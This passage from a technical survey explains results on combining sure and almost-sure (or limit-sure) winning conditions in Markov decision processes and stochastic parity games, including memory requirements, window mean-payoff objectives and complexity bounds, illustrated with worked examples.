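Every round is finite and includes a visit to $c$ or $d$, so every path meets the first condition. With $i+1$ attempts, the agent visits $d$ in round $i$ with probability $2^{-(i+1)}$. These probabilities add up to ½, so the expected number of visits to $d$ over the whole run is ½. The agent therefore visits $d$ infinitely often with probability zero, and the second condition holds almost surely.

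No policy meets both conditions on every path. If chance never leads to $c$, the agent can satisfy the first condition only by returning to $d$ forever, which violates the second.

The policy also needs unlimited memory, because the rounds keep getting longer. An agent with finitely many internal modes must always go to $d$ after at most some fixed number $K$ of failures in a row. Otherwise it would repeat a mode without having visited either state, and could go on like that forever. But with probability one, $K$ failures in a row happen infinitely often, so the agent almost surely visits $d$ infinitely often and the second condition fails. Each condition on its own has a memoryless winning policy, so the need for memory comes from combining them.

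If the second requirement is a reachability goal, finite memory is enough. Berthon and colleagues first remove the states from which the agent cannot meet the parity condition on every path. They then look for a policy that reaches the target almost surely and meets the parity condition on any path that never reaches it. Once the agent reaches the target, it switches to a policy that meets the parity condition from there. For example, a robot that repeatedly pushes ten times and then recharges gets into the room with probability one, and it keeps its battery charged even if the door never opens.

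For all these variants, deciding whether a policy exists is in NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have short proofs that a program can check quickly. Solving ordinary parity games against an adversary is in the same class, and when Berthon and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether this could be done in polynomial time.

### Games, and guarantees within a window

*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018) extends these results to games with both chance and an opponent. The combined question is then coNP-complete, whether or not the agent's memory is limited. A "no" answer still has a short proof, but a "yes" answer probably doesn't always have one. The difficulty comes from mixing the two standards, since the agent can treat two conditions that must hold with probability one as a single almost-sure condition, and two that must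 hold on every path as a single sure condition.

For MDPs, a program can decide whether an agent with finite memory wins by solving an ordinary parity game whose size is proportional to the number of states times the numbers of priorities in the two conditions.

Their result for stochastic games determines who wins, but according to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), it doesn't show how the agent should play. That paper looks for the missing strategies and notes that the opponent can play without memory, while the agent may need infinite memory.

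*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2026) studies agents that earn a payoff at each step. A path meets a threshold for a window of $\ell$ steps if, from some point on, every position starts a stretch of at most $\ell$ steps whose average payoff is at least the threshold. The agent must meet a low threshold on every path and a higher one with probability one.

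In one of their examples, the window has two steps and the thresholds are 1 and 5. An agent at $v_1$ can stay there, which satisfies the low threshold, or go to $v_2$. From $v_2$, chance takes it either to $v_3$, where it can meet the high threshold forever, or back to $v_1$. A failed trip averages less than 1. To reach $v_3$ with probability one, the agent must keep trying until it succeeds. On the path where every trip fails, the low averages never stop, which violates the low threshold. Unlike in the example of Berthon and colleagues, where a visit to $d$ makes up for missing $c$, the agent cannot make up for a failed trip later, because each window has to be good on its own.

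If the agent instead stops after $N$ trips and stays at $v_1$, every path meets the low threshold, and the probability of meeting the high one tends to 1 as $N$ grows. The agent can therefore combine the guarantee of the low threshold on every path with limit-sure winning for the high one, but not with almost-sure winning. For a window objective alone in an MDP, limit-sure and almost-sure winning are equivalent.

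Neither combined problem is harder than its parts. If the window length is fixed, an algorithm solves them in time polynomial in the model size and the window length. If each path may have its own window length, they are in NP ∩ coNP.

The exact probabilities don't affect which states win under either combination, but they do affect the limit-sure policies, because the agent has to know when to give up. If each trip to $v_2$ succeeds with probability ½, seven trips are enough for a 99% chance of reaching $v_3$. If each succeeds with probability 0.001, the agent needs 4,603 trips. Gaba and Guha prove that, in the worst case, the memory needed for this count grows exponentially with the number of states.
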